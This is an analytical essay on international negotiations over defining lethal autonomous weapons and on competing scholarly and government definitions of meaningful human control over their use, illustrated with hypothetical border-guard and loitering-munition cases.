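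According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the chair stated for the record before the group adopted the paragraph that a system is judged by what it can do, not by its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them.

A ship's gun that can find and shoot down missiles by itself therefore belongs to the class even while its crew aims it by hand. Article 36 would classify by use instead. An armed drone approaching a target is part of an autonomous weapon system when a separate computer and sensor direct it, but not when an operator directs it at a specific target. This fits the legal duties better, because whether a commander complies with the law depends on the particular attack. But a weapons reviewer examining the drone before it is used can assess only its capabilities, and even those may be hard to determine.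 If the quadcopter waits for approval before each attack but its owner can turn off that step in a menu, it is capable of attacking alone. The chair's explanation doesn't settle whether the same is true if removing the step would take a software update.

### Components, deaths and the human operator

Britain preferred "operate together" because "functionally integrated" had no understood definition. The chair maintained that the new phrase conveyed the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. "Functionally integrated" suggested that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A missile battery needs its launcher but can fire without data from a military weather station, so the old phrase excluded the station. The new phrase could include it, since the station and the battery may well operate together.

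Sari is more concerned about networks in which the sensor that spots a target, the computer that confirms it and the weapon that fires can change from one attack to the next. Nobody can list the components of such a system beforehand. Read literally, "is capable of" might even cover any sensor that could contribute to an attack. A state might then have to conduct a legal review, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, of equipment that nobody regards as a weapon. Sari does not think a wide approach is necessarily a flaw. Drafters have a good reason to take one, because an army could escape a characterisation that covered only single devices by putting the camera on one drone and the explosive on another. Pakistan accepted "operate together" on the understanding that it covers components spread across separate units.

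Delegations had been arguing about lethality for a decade. China, India, Israel, Russia, the United States and others insisted on the word "lethal" because it is in the group's mandate. Varella records that Brazil, Mexico, Switzerland and many more replied that international humanitarian law does not distinguish weapons by whether they kill. On 31 August 2026 the chair tried adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence and admitted that he needed it to get consensus. Panama asked about a civilian who loses a limb but survives. Pakistan warned that if classification depended on the outcome of an attack, nobody could classify a weapon until it had fired.

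The group eventually adopted the words "in a way that results in loss of life". According to the chair's recorded explanation, "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, so a weapon only has to be capable of killing, even though the adopted words look very much like a test of outcome. The chair also asked delegations to read the sentence together with subparagraph (b), so a weapon that can kill stays in the class even when it only destroys an empty truck. Systems that cannot kill are excluded. Belgium worried that this would leave out cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, and a drone that picked out people but could only stun them would probably be outside the class.

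In December the question was whether an operator intervened in identifying, selecting and engaging the target, but paragraph 25 refers only to intervention by a human being "operating the system". The sensible reading is that this intervention has to come after activation. If launching a quadcopter counted as operating it and therefore as intervening, no weapon would be autonomous, since somebody always switches it on. A weapon whose operator can veto an attack still belongs to the class, because it can attack when nobody uses the veto.

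### The exemption for a specific target

More cases may depend on subparagraph (a) than on the main sentence. It excludes a system from the class if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair's example of a group was a particular formation that those people had identified. Settling only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, such as "trucks of this model", is not enough to exclude the system.

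Norway gave examples on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript. It said that one enemy vehicle with a known number plate would be a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road would be a specific group. Three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would be neither, even if the operator had picked each one. Bangladesh wanted a person to choose every member of a group, but the chair deliberately kept the looser wording.

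Delegations found it harder to agree on how to treat time. Ireland pointed out that an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer the weapon operates. The chair also had in mind systems that lie dormant for long periods after someone has set their targets, and so proposed exempting a system only if people determined both the targets and "the moment of engagement". Turkey objected that loitering munitions and fire-and-forget missiles would then fall inside the class, because the weapon itself selects the moment to strike. Singapore said the same of torpedoes. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "the timing of the attack". The explanation the chair finally recorded covers who chose the targets but does not mention time.

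The main sentence therefore classifies a weapon by what it can do, but the exemption depends on what people did before a given attack. The truck-hunting quadcopter belongs to the class because of its capability, but may fall outside it when a commander sends it after a particular convoy. This makes it awkward to put the quadcopter on a list of regulated weapons. The characterisation is not final, and subparagraph (c) leaves room for governments to change it.

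### What "offensive" would spare

The 2015 letter exempts weapons only by limiting its ban to "offensive" ones, a test that the main sentence of paragraph 25 does not use. A gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship could protect merchant vessels one week, as the ship escorts them through a strait, and protect an invasion the next, as the ship covers troops landing on a neighbour's coast. The gun is the same both times, and it may be more valuable to the invader, who could not risk bringing the ship so close without it.

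International humanitarian law (IHL) does not distinguish between offence and defence. Under Additional Protocol I, violence against an enemy counts as an attack "whether in offence or in defence", so soldiers defending a village have the same duties as soldiers assaulting it. A separate body of law, on when states may use force, does distinguish aggression from self-defence, but it applies to the war rather than to the weapons used in it. Nearly every government that goes to war claims to be defending itself, so if "offensive" meant "used by the aggressor", each side would consider only the other side's weapons illegal.

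A drafter could instead call a weapon defensive if its role is to hold ground. A quadcopter that patrols its owner's border and kills anyone who crosses would then be legal, even though the letter's own example of an autonomous weapon is an armed quadcopter that searches for people and kills them. The Ukrainian drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut might also be legal, because Ukraine was resisting an invasion. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says these combatants were probably the first people killed by autonomous weapons.

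The 2015 signatories probably meant to spare guns and missiles that intercept incoming fire. Navies had relied on these for decades, and few signatories can have wanted to leave a ship's crew defenceless. The letter's arms race argument also concerns cheap weapons that spread, unlike a ship's gun. If so, the drafter would do better to name the targets than to use the word "offensive". Czechia did this in August 2026, when it asked the GGE not to cover systems that respond to "incoming material threats", such as missile defences and active protection for vehicles.

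Article 36 would allow the same systems but still regulate them. It counts Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Aegis as autonomous weapons but sees no risk that a treaty would ban them. Their operators can understand what triggers them and can limit where and how long they run, and the systems fire at weapons instead of people.

### Banning weapons that people trigger

The ICRC and Article 36 would base the main prohibition on that last distinction. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those with a target profile that represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty, which left anti-vehicle mines legal.

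The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also fears that the weapons would reach police forces, which human rights law allows to use lethal force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire or modify them.

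Article 36 considers it dehumanising to let a machine harm people as a result of processing data about them, an objection that better sensors would not remove. Software said to tell combatants from civilians would also make a determination that belongs to a human commander. Stop Killer Robots told the GGE that a ban was part of the answer to algorithms that reproduce racism, sexism and ableism, according to another United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session.

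Governments that oppose new prohibitions in general can use the same arguments against this one. In September 2026 Russia told the committee preparing the CCW's November conference that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that lethal autonomous weapons systems could reduce the harm of war, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States objected to a different paragraph, refusing to support a new prohibition that existing ones already covered. For anti-personnel weapons, the American argument would be that existing law already forbids using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender wherever soldiers may surrender. If the weapon can recognise surrender, the case for a ban is weaker.

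The line also produces some strange results. A quadcopter that attacks army trucks kills their drivers, but the ICRC's ban would not cover it because a truck triggers the attack. The ban would cover a quadcopter that targeted the driver, even if it used a much smaller charge and spared people nearby. Soldiers defending a trench in an area that all civilians have fled could fairly ask why they may shell advancing infantry but not send quadcopters against them, since a shell cannot detect a surrender either.

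Supporters of the ban can reasonably reply that if the soldiers in the trench raise a white flag, an observer can stop the guns before the next salvo, whereas a quadcopter without a radio link goes on choosing victims unless it recognises the flag by itself. This argument is weaker for a quadcopter that an operator is watching and can recall. Banning that kind would need a practical justification, such as that a simple rule is easier to enforce than a judgment about each attack. A simple rule has worked fairly well for mines, whose fuses an inspector can examine, but a quadcopter's target profile is a file that a technician could change from trucks to people in minutes.

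The ICRC would also restrict weapons aimed at objects, confining them to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would rule out vehicles that soldiers have only taken over temporarily. The December 2025 draft included a limit to military objects, but later drafts dropped it. The proposed ban would also cover development, but the GGE removed references to design and development from its final text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The campaign for a ban has continued since the November conference. On 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for governments to revisit the ban.

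### Six systems under four wordings

The differences are easier to see with actual kinds of weapon:

- A ship's close-in gun detects incoming missiles and fires at them automatically.
- An anti-vehicle mine explodes under the weight of a vehicle.
- An anti-radar loitering munition attacks the source of a radar signal that it picks up.
- A lock-on drone has a pilot who flies it and chooses the target, and software that steers it for the last few seconds in case of jamming.
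- A face-matching quadcopter searches for people whose faces are in its memory and attacks them.
- A decision-support system proposes targets to people, who decide whether to attack.

In the table, "in" means that the characterisation covers a system, not that the system is illegal. The column for the 2015 letter assumes that the signatories wanted to ban all offensive autonomous weapons.

| System | December 2025 draft | Paragraph 25, September 2026 | 2015 letter | ICRC's proposed ban |
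|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun | In | In, if it can also hit crewed aircraft or boats | Depends on "offensive"; probably legal | Legal |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Depends on "identify" | Depends on "identify" | Depends on "offensive" and on whether a mine "selects" | Legal |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | In | In, unless people chose a particular radar | Depends on "offensive"; probably banned | Legal |
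| Lock-on drone | Out, if it cannot change targets | Out, if it cannot change targets | Legal, if it cannot change targets | Legal, if it cannot change targets |
| Face-matching quadcopter | In | In with many faces; perhaps out with one | Depends on "offensive"; probably banned | Banned with many faces; perhaps legal with one |
| Decision-support system | Out | Out alone; depends on the reader within a network | Legal | Legal alone; depends on the reader within a network |

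The lock-on drone is clearly not an autonomous weapon if its software can only follow the object that the pilot chose. If the software can select another target when it loses that object, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's ban clearly does not cover the gun, the mine or the loitering munition, because none of them reacts to a person. But its separate rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature would still rule out a mine that cannot tell a tank from a tractor.

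People can disagree about whether a mine "identifies" anything, because its target profile is only a weight. China wanted the characterisation of autonomous weapons to exclude those that targets set off passively. The disagreement may matter little in practice, since the CCW already has separate rules on mines.

The characterisation excludes decision-support software as long as a person decides on each attack. On Sari's literal reading, the same program counts as a component of an autonomous weapon if it can also send coordinates straight to an armed drone. Australia, however, understood that the group did not aim to cover software that only supplies information.

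The face-matching quadcopter is the most worrying case. If it stores fifty faces, it is a LAWS on Norway's reading, because fifty people scattered across a battlefield are not a specific group. If it stores only one, it resembles the vehicle with the known number plate and may fall outside paragraph 25. The ICRC's ban applies only to LAWS, so it would then not cover a machine that searches a city for one named person and kills whoever its software takes for that person. The 2015 signatories listed assassination among the uses they feared. A drafter could close the gap by banning weapons triggered by their human targets, whether or not those weapons count as LAWS.

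## Deciding what makes human control meaningful

Once drafters have decided which weapons a rule covers, they still have to decide how much control a person must have over them. Suppose a guard at a border post watches a screen where software linked to a camera and a machine gun draws a box around anyone it classes as an enemy soldier. The gun fires only if the guard presses a button. The picture is too coarse to show whether the person in the box is carrying a rifle or a rake. The guard has no other way to check, and presses the button every time.

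Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition that homes in on the signal of one model of air-defence radar. The commander has not chosen a particular radar and cannot recall the weapon. But it can fly only over four square kilometres of desert, where soldiers searching an hour earlier found no civilians. After thirty minutes, it disarms itself and crashes.

The guard's gun is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each target. The commander's munition is an autonomous weapon, yet the commander knows much more than the guard about who might die. Scholars, governments and campaigners have proposed dozens of definitions of meaningful human control since 2013. The best-known ones lead to the same conclusion about whether the guard has such control, but to different conclusions about the commander.

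### A phrase with a gap in it

Article 36, the British campaign group, introduced the phrase in a 2013 paper on British government policy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, list the paper's three requirements:

- *Information.* The operator and the others planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting any specific object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
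- *Action.* A human operator must do something positive to start the attack.
- *Accountability.* The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The guard acts without knowing why the software drew a box around that person. The commander knows the area, the aim and the likely effects, but can give only a general reason why the weapon would attack a specific object: it will be transmitting like that model of radar. One could argue either way about whether that is enough under the 2013 wording.

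Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, wrote in the group's background paper for the April 2016 Geneva meeting that "meaningful" mainly indicates that the necessary form of control "requires further definition in policy discourse". He thought that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would also need defining. He preferred "meaningful" partly because it implies human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. In his view, critics who called the word vague had missed the point, since the group had always offered it as a way to organise the debate.

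That defence is fair for a discussion paper. It is weaker for the open letter of July 2015, whose signatories used the phrase "meaningful human control" in demanding a ban while it was still unsettled what makes control meaningful. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, also funded research on that question.

Moyes started from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. The second premise describes the guard almost exactly, so Article 36 had excluded that case before it defined anything else, but the premises do not settle the commander's case.

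### What the control is for

People want human control for different reasons, and the reason largely determines how much of it they ask for.

If the purpose of human control is to keep attacks lawful, an accurate enough machine might do instead. Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist who opposed the ban proposed in 2015, has argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has more information, and that it does not shoot out of fear or revenge. If such a robot obeyed the law of war more reliably than soldiers do, requiring a human to approve each shot might lead to more unlawful attacks. The guard does not make attacks any more lawful. If the software boxes a hundred people, ten of them farmers, the guard approves all hundred and so kills ten farmers, as many as the software would have killed alone. The commander does well by this standard because, as far as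 anyone could find out, there is nobody in the area whom the law forbids the weapon to harm.

Moyes, like the ICRC, holds that only people can apply the law, and calls the idea of programming legal judgment into a machine an "abrogation of human legal agency". This objection would hold however accurate the machines became. But it only shows that a person must make a legal judgment about each attack, and the commander made one before launch.

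If the aim of human control is responsibility, someone must be answerable for what the weapon does. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that an army can fight justly only if someone can fairly take the blame for the deaths it causes. He considered three candidates for that blame when a weapon really makes its own choices. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict what it will do once it has learned from experience. The commanding officer did not choose the targets. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that if none of the three can fairly be blamed, using the weapon is unethical.

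An army could formally close this gap by making commanders liable for whatever their weapons do. Sparrow thought that would be unfair to the commanders, and the guard's case shows why. The guard pressed the button and would be the obvious person to prosecute, but had no means of recognising a farmer. The officer who set up the post with that camera deserves more of the blame. But it is fair to hold the commander of the anti-radar weapon responsible for the consequences, because that commander knows what the weapon reacts to, has had the area searched and has set the time limit. Sparrow's argument applies best to weapons whose behaviour the person launching them could not foresee, and a simple radar-seeker is hardly one of those.

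If the aim is to protect dignity, a person must decide on each death. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. Peter Asaro, another co-founder of the robot arms control committee, argues that rights to dignity, which he finds in the Geneva Conventions and other documents, require human judgment. On this view, a machine may not make the decision even if a person would have made the same one. Both of our cases fail this requirement, because the guard decides about each person only formally, knowing nothing about them, and the commander has never considered the three soldiers operating the radar.

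A strict rule of this kind would also rule out much ordinary artillery fire, since a gunner shelling a trench does not consider each soldier in it. Someone defending the rule on grounds of dignity could answer that the gunner at least decides to fire on the people in that trench at that moment. Or they could confine the rule to weapons that target people, as Article 36 and the ICRC do in their proposed ban, and accept the deaths of a radar crew as they accept those of a tank crew. The commander could then keep the munition, but more because of what it targets than because of human control.

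Horowitz and Scharre divide the debate slightly differently. They find that some writers treat meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that armies can comply with existing law. Others take what Horowitz and Scharre call a more maximalist position, that control is a separate requirement and a weapon without it should be illegal even if an army could use it while complying with every other rule. Arkin's argument is a strong reply to the first group but almost irrelevant to the second.

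### What the operator must know and be able to stop

In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed three "minimum necessary standards". First, a commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area and its context, and able to notice and react to any changes since the attack was planned. Second, they must think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider the nature of the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and the likely incidental and possible accidental effects. Third, there must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

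Neither the guard nor the commander has meaningful control. The guard could abort an attack by not pressing the button, but lacks the necessary awareness and has no basis for deliberation. The commander deliberated properly, but lost sight of the area at launch and cannot abort the attack.

Horowitz and Scharre think these standards describe a kind of control that has rarely existed in war. Commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the catapult, and nobody could ever call back a rock. They looked instead at how people control weapons that armies already use. A fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft too far away to see, relying entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defences that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or planes under human supervision, without anyone approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre regard the people in these cases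 as having control, and extract three components from them:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

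To show what the definition excludes, Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no meaningful control over it. The fighter pilot also reacts to signals from a machine, but combines them with other knowledge to judge whether the shot is lawful. The guard is much closer to the person with the light bulb than to the pilot. The commander satisfies all three components if the munition has been properly tested, because Horowitz and Scharre do not require a means of recall.

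They also let an operator rely on someone else's decision, though not with "blind trust". The guard might therefore have a defence if another officer had established that no civilian could reach the zone in front of the gun. The guard could reasonably act on that knowledge, and the coarse picture would matter less. Control would then come mostly from that officer.

The weak point in Horowitz and Scharre's definition is their choice of cases. They say that a definition is impractical if it excludes weapons in uncontroversial use today, so theirs was bound to allow current practice. That is sensible if they want governments to adopt it. But some of these weapons may be uncontroversial only because militaries have used them at sea or against missiles, and a definition based on such cases may be too lenient for weapons used in a city.

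Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, avoid a threshold. They describe conditions that increase human control over any technology and leave governments to decide how much is enough:

- The technology is predictable within parameters that people understand.
- It is reliable, and degrades gracefully instead of failing catastrophically.
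- It is transparent, so that a practical user, and not only an ideal one in a laboratory, can find out what goals and reasoning it is following.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
- A person starts the process while the information about the context is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable to a certain standard, including the organisations that produced the system.

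Roff and Moyes accept that the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. The timer in the commander's munition might therefore count as timely intervention. It cannot respond to a family driving into the area, but it ends the danger after half an hour. The guard can intervene at every shot but still scores badly, because the system is opaque and the information is poor.

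They also want control before a war (through design, purchasing and training), during attacks, and afterwards (through accountability). This includes people such as the buyer of the guard's camera, whom a definition limited to the moment of firing tends to leave out.

### Levels of control

Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who co-founded the robot arms control committee, instead ranked weapons by how a person and a program divide the work of choosing targets. Sharkey's scale, published in 2014, has five levels:

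1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Sharkey accepts the first level if the human has the full awareness described in the committee's standards, and the second if the human really deliberates about the listed targets. He rejects the third because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. At the fourth level, the attack goes ahead unless the human stops it, so the target is attacked even when the human is too unsure to act.

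The guard is at level three and the commander at level five. Sharkey rejects both, but the scale ranks the guard's control above the commander's, which seems the wrong way round. The scale measures human involvement in selecting each target and doesn't count limits that a human sets beforehand. Although there was plenty of deliberation before the launch, it doesn't move the commander up to level one, because it concerned a type of target in a particular place and Sharkey means deliberation about the target itself.

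Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate. They use a similar scale but argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. Requiring a person to choose each target would make a ship's missile defence useless, while a level low enough for missile defence would be dangerous in a street. Whatever the level, they want the human to play three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the human helps to prevent indiscriminate attacks when the weapon goes wrong. As an "accountability attractor", the human meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility, and as a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The guard fails in all three roles, which correspond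 closely to lawfulness, responsibility and dignity.

They require the higher levels of control by default, unless states have agreed internationally on an exception for a listed kind of weapon and use. They justify this by the uncertainty about how autonomous weapons will behave. The commander would therefore have to wait until states had agreed on an exception, perhaps for weapons that attack military radars in places without civilians. This rule has the attraction of putting the burden of proof on the army that wants less control, but it depends on states agreeing on the exceptions. States have found it hard enough to agree on a description of the weapons, and an army that thinks it needs an anti-radar munition is unlikely to stop using it in the meantime.

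### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven moved furthest from the idea that control means a person pressing a button. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they borrow from a theory of free will in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. They apply this idea to a weapon together with the people and procedures around it, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

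*Tracking* means that the whole system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The test is whether changing a fact would change the outcome as those people's reasons require. If the soldier in the guard's red box were a farmer, the gun would still fire, so the system does not track the fact that matters most. If the enemy radar were turned off, the commander's munition would find nothing to attack, as it should. But if the two sides agreed a truce ten minutes after launch, the munition would attack anyway. Tracking is evidently a matter of degree, and the commander's precautions make failures unlikely but still possible.

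*Tracing* means that one can trace the outcome back to at least one person who designed or used the system and is in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The commander meets this condition but the guard does not, although the officer who set up the post might.

Neither condition requires anyone to act at the moment of the attack, so a more autonomous weapon can be under more control than a less autonomous one. This explains the guard and the commander better than Sharkey's levels do. It may worry campaigners, because a machine that reliably distinguished farmers from soldiers would meet the tracking condition with no human watching. The conditions are also hard to use as law, because an inspector can check whether a munition has a timer but would struggle to establish how it would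 respond to every morally relevant fact.

Later writers have tried to make this approach more practical. Calvert (2025), who works in a transport department, offers a framework meant for any field, not only weapons, in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2025) asks whether these systems extend human will or replace it, and argues that armies which use them as "will-extending" systems can keep control and responsibility. The munition extends the commander's will fairly well, but the software at the border post has in effect replaced the guard's.

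Others spread control across more people. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of work on military human-machine teams assigns every moral decision to humans and treats control as emerging from several people interacting at different moments. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute urges experts to trace the human judgment that goes into an autonomous weapon throughout its life cycle. Both are realistic about how armies work. But with enough people involved, each could assume that another had done the checking, which may be how the guard's post came about.

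### From conditions to a procedure

Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, thought that the debate had too many separate lists. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, gathered statements made between 2013 and 2021 by governments, organisations and scholars about what control requires, and combined them into five elements. The central figure is the "deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon, and the order matters because each element depends on those before it:

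1. *Awareness.* The deployer understands the weapon, the environment, and how the weapon will react to that environment, including to enemy countermeasures.
2. *Weaponeering.* The deployer decides whether to use this weapon at all.
3. *Context control.* The deployer restricts the weapon's targets and behaviour, limits where and when it operates, or keeps a link through which a person can supervise and intervene.
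4. *Prediction.* Awareness and these restrictions together allow the deployer to foresee the effects.
5. *Accountability.* Because the deployer knew what would happen and caused it, others can assign responsibility for violations.

The commander can follow the whole procedure. Awareness of countermeasures means asking whether the enemy could lure the munition with a decoy transmitter, which matters less where a decoy could only draw it to another patch of empty desert. Kwik considers the decision whether to launch the most powerful form of control over any weapon. The missing radio link is a drawback, and many of Kwik's sources put great emphasis on being able to abort, but a link is only one of several kinds of context control.

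The guard lacks awareness. Kwik lists three reasons why a person supposedly supervising a weapon may not really control it: ignorance of the system, automation bias, and too little knowledge of the surroundings. At least the last applies to the guard. In any case, the guard is only an operator. The deployer is the officer who chose the gun and the camera and should have seen that no guard could check the targets.

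This definition is the most usable for someone planning an attack, but it resolves fewer disagreements than it seems to. Kwik gave every statement equal weight and looked for what the statements had in common, a method that works best where people already agree. One peer reviewer praised Kwik for isolating the few real controversies, but found him very reluctant to express an opinion on them. The reviewer also highlighted Kwik's point that predictability and accountability are goals of control, not parts of it. If they are goals, a commander exercises control by gathering information, making choices and setting limits.

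### Where the definitions disagree

| Definition | Does the guard have control? | Does the commander? | What decides the commander's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | No | Arguable | Whether a target profile explains the attack on a "specific object" |
| Robot arms control committee, 2014 | No | No | No view of the area after launch, and no way to abort |
| Sharkey, 2014 | No | No | Nobody selects the individual target |
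| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | No | Yes, if the weapon is well tested | Enough information at launch to judge lawfulness |
| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Little | Much more, but they set no threshold | Predictability; perhaps the timer |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018 | No | Largely | How far the attack would change if the facts did |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | Not by default | Whether states have agreed an exception |
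| Kwik, 2022 | No | Yes | Awareness and limits make up for the missing link |

The guard is the one arrangement that all of these writers reject, and a treaty that merely required a person to approve each target would allow it.

They disagree about whether somebody must choose the individual target and whether somebody must be able to stop the weapon after the commander launches it. Requiring somebody to choose the individual target would rule out nearly every autonomous weapon by definition, so a drafter who adopts that requirement might as well call it a ban. The ability to stop the weapon is an additional safeguard, but its value depends on how much can change during the flight, and little will change in thirty minutes over empty desert. It also requires a radio link, which the enemy may jam, and there tends to be a lot of jamming around air-defence radars. It therefore seems reasonable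 to let strict limits on time and area replace the ability to abort in a case like this one, but not over a city.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses a different formula, which predates Article 36's phrase. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department kept that requirement in 2023. Judgment is less demanding than control. The commander exercised judgment once, before launch, and would satisfy the formula even if we thought control ended at launch. The phrase "over the use of force" is also broader than Article 36's "over individual attacks", so a decision about a whole operation might satisfy it.

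The department has never publicly defined "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the old one, and the Arms Control Association noted that it again did not explain the phrase. The vagueness isn't due to a lack of expertise, since Scharre and Horowitz, who wrote one of the clearest definitions of meaningful human control, both worked on the American directive. Scharre, who analysed the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), had led the working group for the 2012 original, and Horowitz was the official in charge of the 2023 update.

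The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives the most detail on requirements that resemble their third component, which concerns design, testing and training. Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, or else stop or request further instructions. Operators need controls they can readily understand, feedback on the state of the system, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The technology must be transparent to the relevant staff, who must be able to audit and explain it.

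The guard's screen would probably violate these rules, which call for an interface that supports "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. But senior officials may never review the screen, because the department classes a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has chosen as semi-autonomous, and exempts such weapons from senior review unless they also have an autonomous mode.

The commander's munition, by contrast, needs both senior approvals, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree each time. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change so much that they fall outside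 what the officials approved, the army must start the process again.

The strictness of the American review therefore depends on who selects the target, not on how much that person knows. This is a defensible way to direct the attention of busy officials, since an autonomous weapon that malfunctions could attack many wrong targets in a row. But the guard, whose position fails every definition, gets the lighter scrutiny. The 2023 version added a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review and a working group to help officials through that review. According to Breaking Defense, it added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

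On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Under the memorandum, AI systems should respect the chain of command, but the words "human judgment" do not appear. It does require AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Taken literally, this is stricter than the directive on one point, because the commander, who cannot correct a munition after launch, would not meet the requirement. It would help the guard little, because a guard who cannot tell a farmer from a soldier does not know when a correction is needed.

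Nguyen and Horowitz explain in their Council on Foreign Relations assessment that the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. This fits Sparrow's demand that somebody be answerable, but only if the people in the chain know enough to deserve the blame.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a hasty revision if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, the day before the expert group in Geneva adopted its report. The Pentagon had still not released the update in late September, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), and does not appear to have done so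 by early December. Until it does, the 2023 text remains the published policy.

Some members of Congress don't want to leave the matter to the Pentagon. In June they added parts of the directive to the annual defence bill, including some of its testing rules, along with a duty to report incidents to Congress. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who was behind some of the provisions, said lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm", which is close to the argument from dignity. But the guard also has a conscience and no way to use it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill also required human judgment without detailing what that would look like.

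## Deciding when control is exercised and how wide an attack may be

The guard who approves every target on a coarse screen lacks control partly because nobody else has checked the targets either. In a planned air strike, the pilot may know just as little about what the bomb will hit, but other people have spent a long time checking the target. A rule on human control therefore has to specify when people must exercise it. It also has to specify how much violence one decision can cover, since a commander might launch a weapon to operate for forty minutes or for a week.

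### From the objective to the damage report

Armed forces call the whole process targeting. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Commanders set objectives, such as cutting off supplies to part of the front.
2. Intelligence staff propose targets that would serve the objective, legal advisers check them, and a commander approves them.
3. Staff estimate the harm to civilians and recommend weapons and aiming points that would reduce it. The commander weighs the remaining harm against the military advantage and may add restrictions.
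4. A crew carries out the attack.
5. The crew and other staff assess the damage.

People make decisions at every step of targeting. If there is time to plan, officers call the process *deliberate targeting*. For a target that turns up unexpectedly, they go through much the same steps faster and call it *dynamic targeting*. The crew's part has six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

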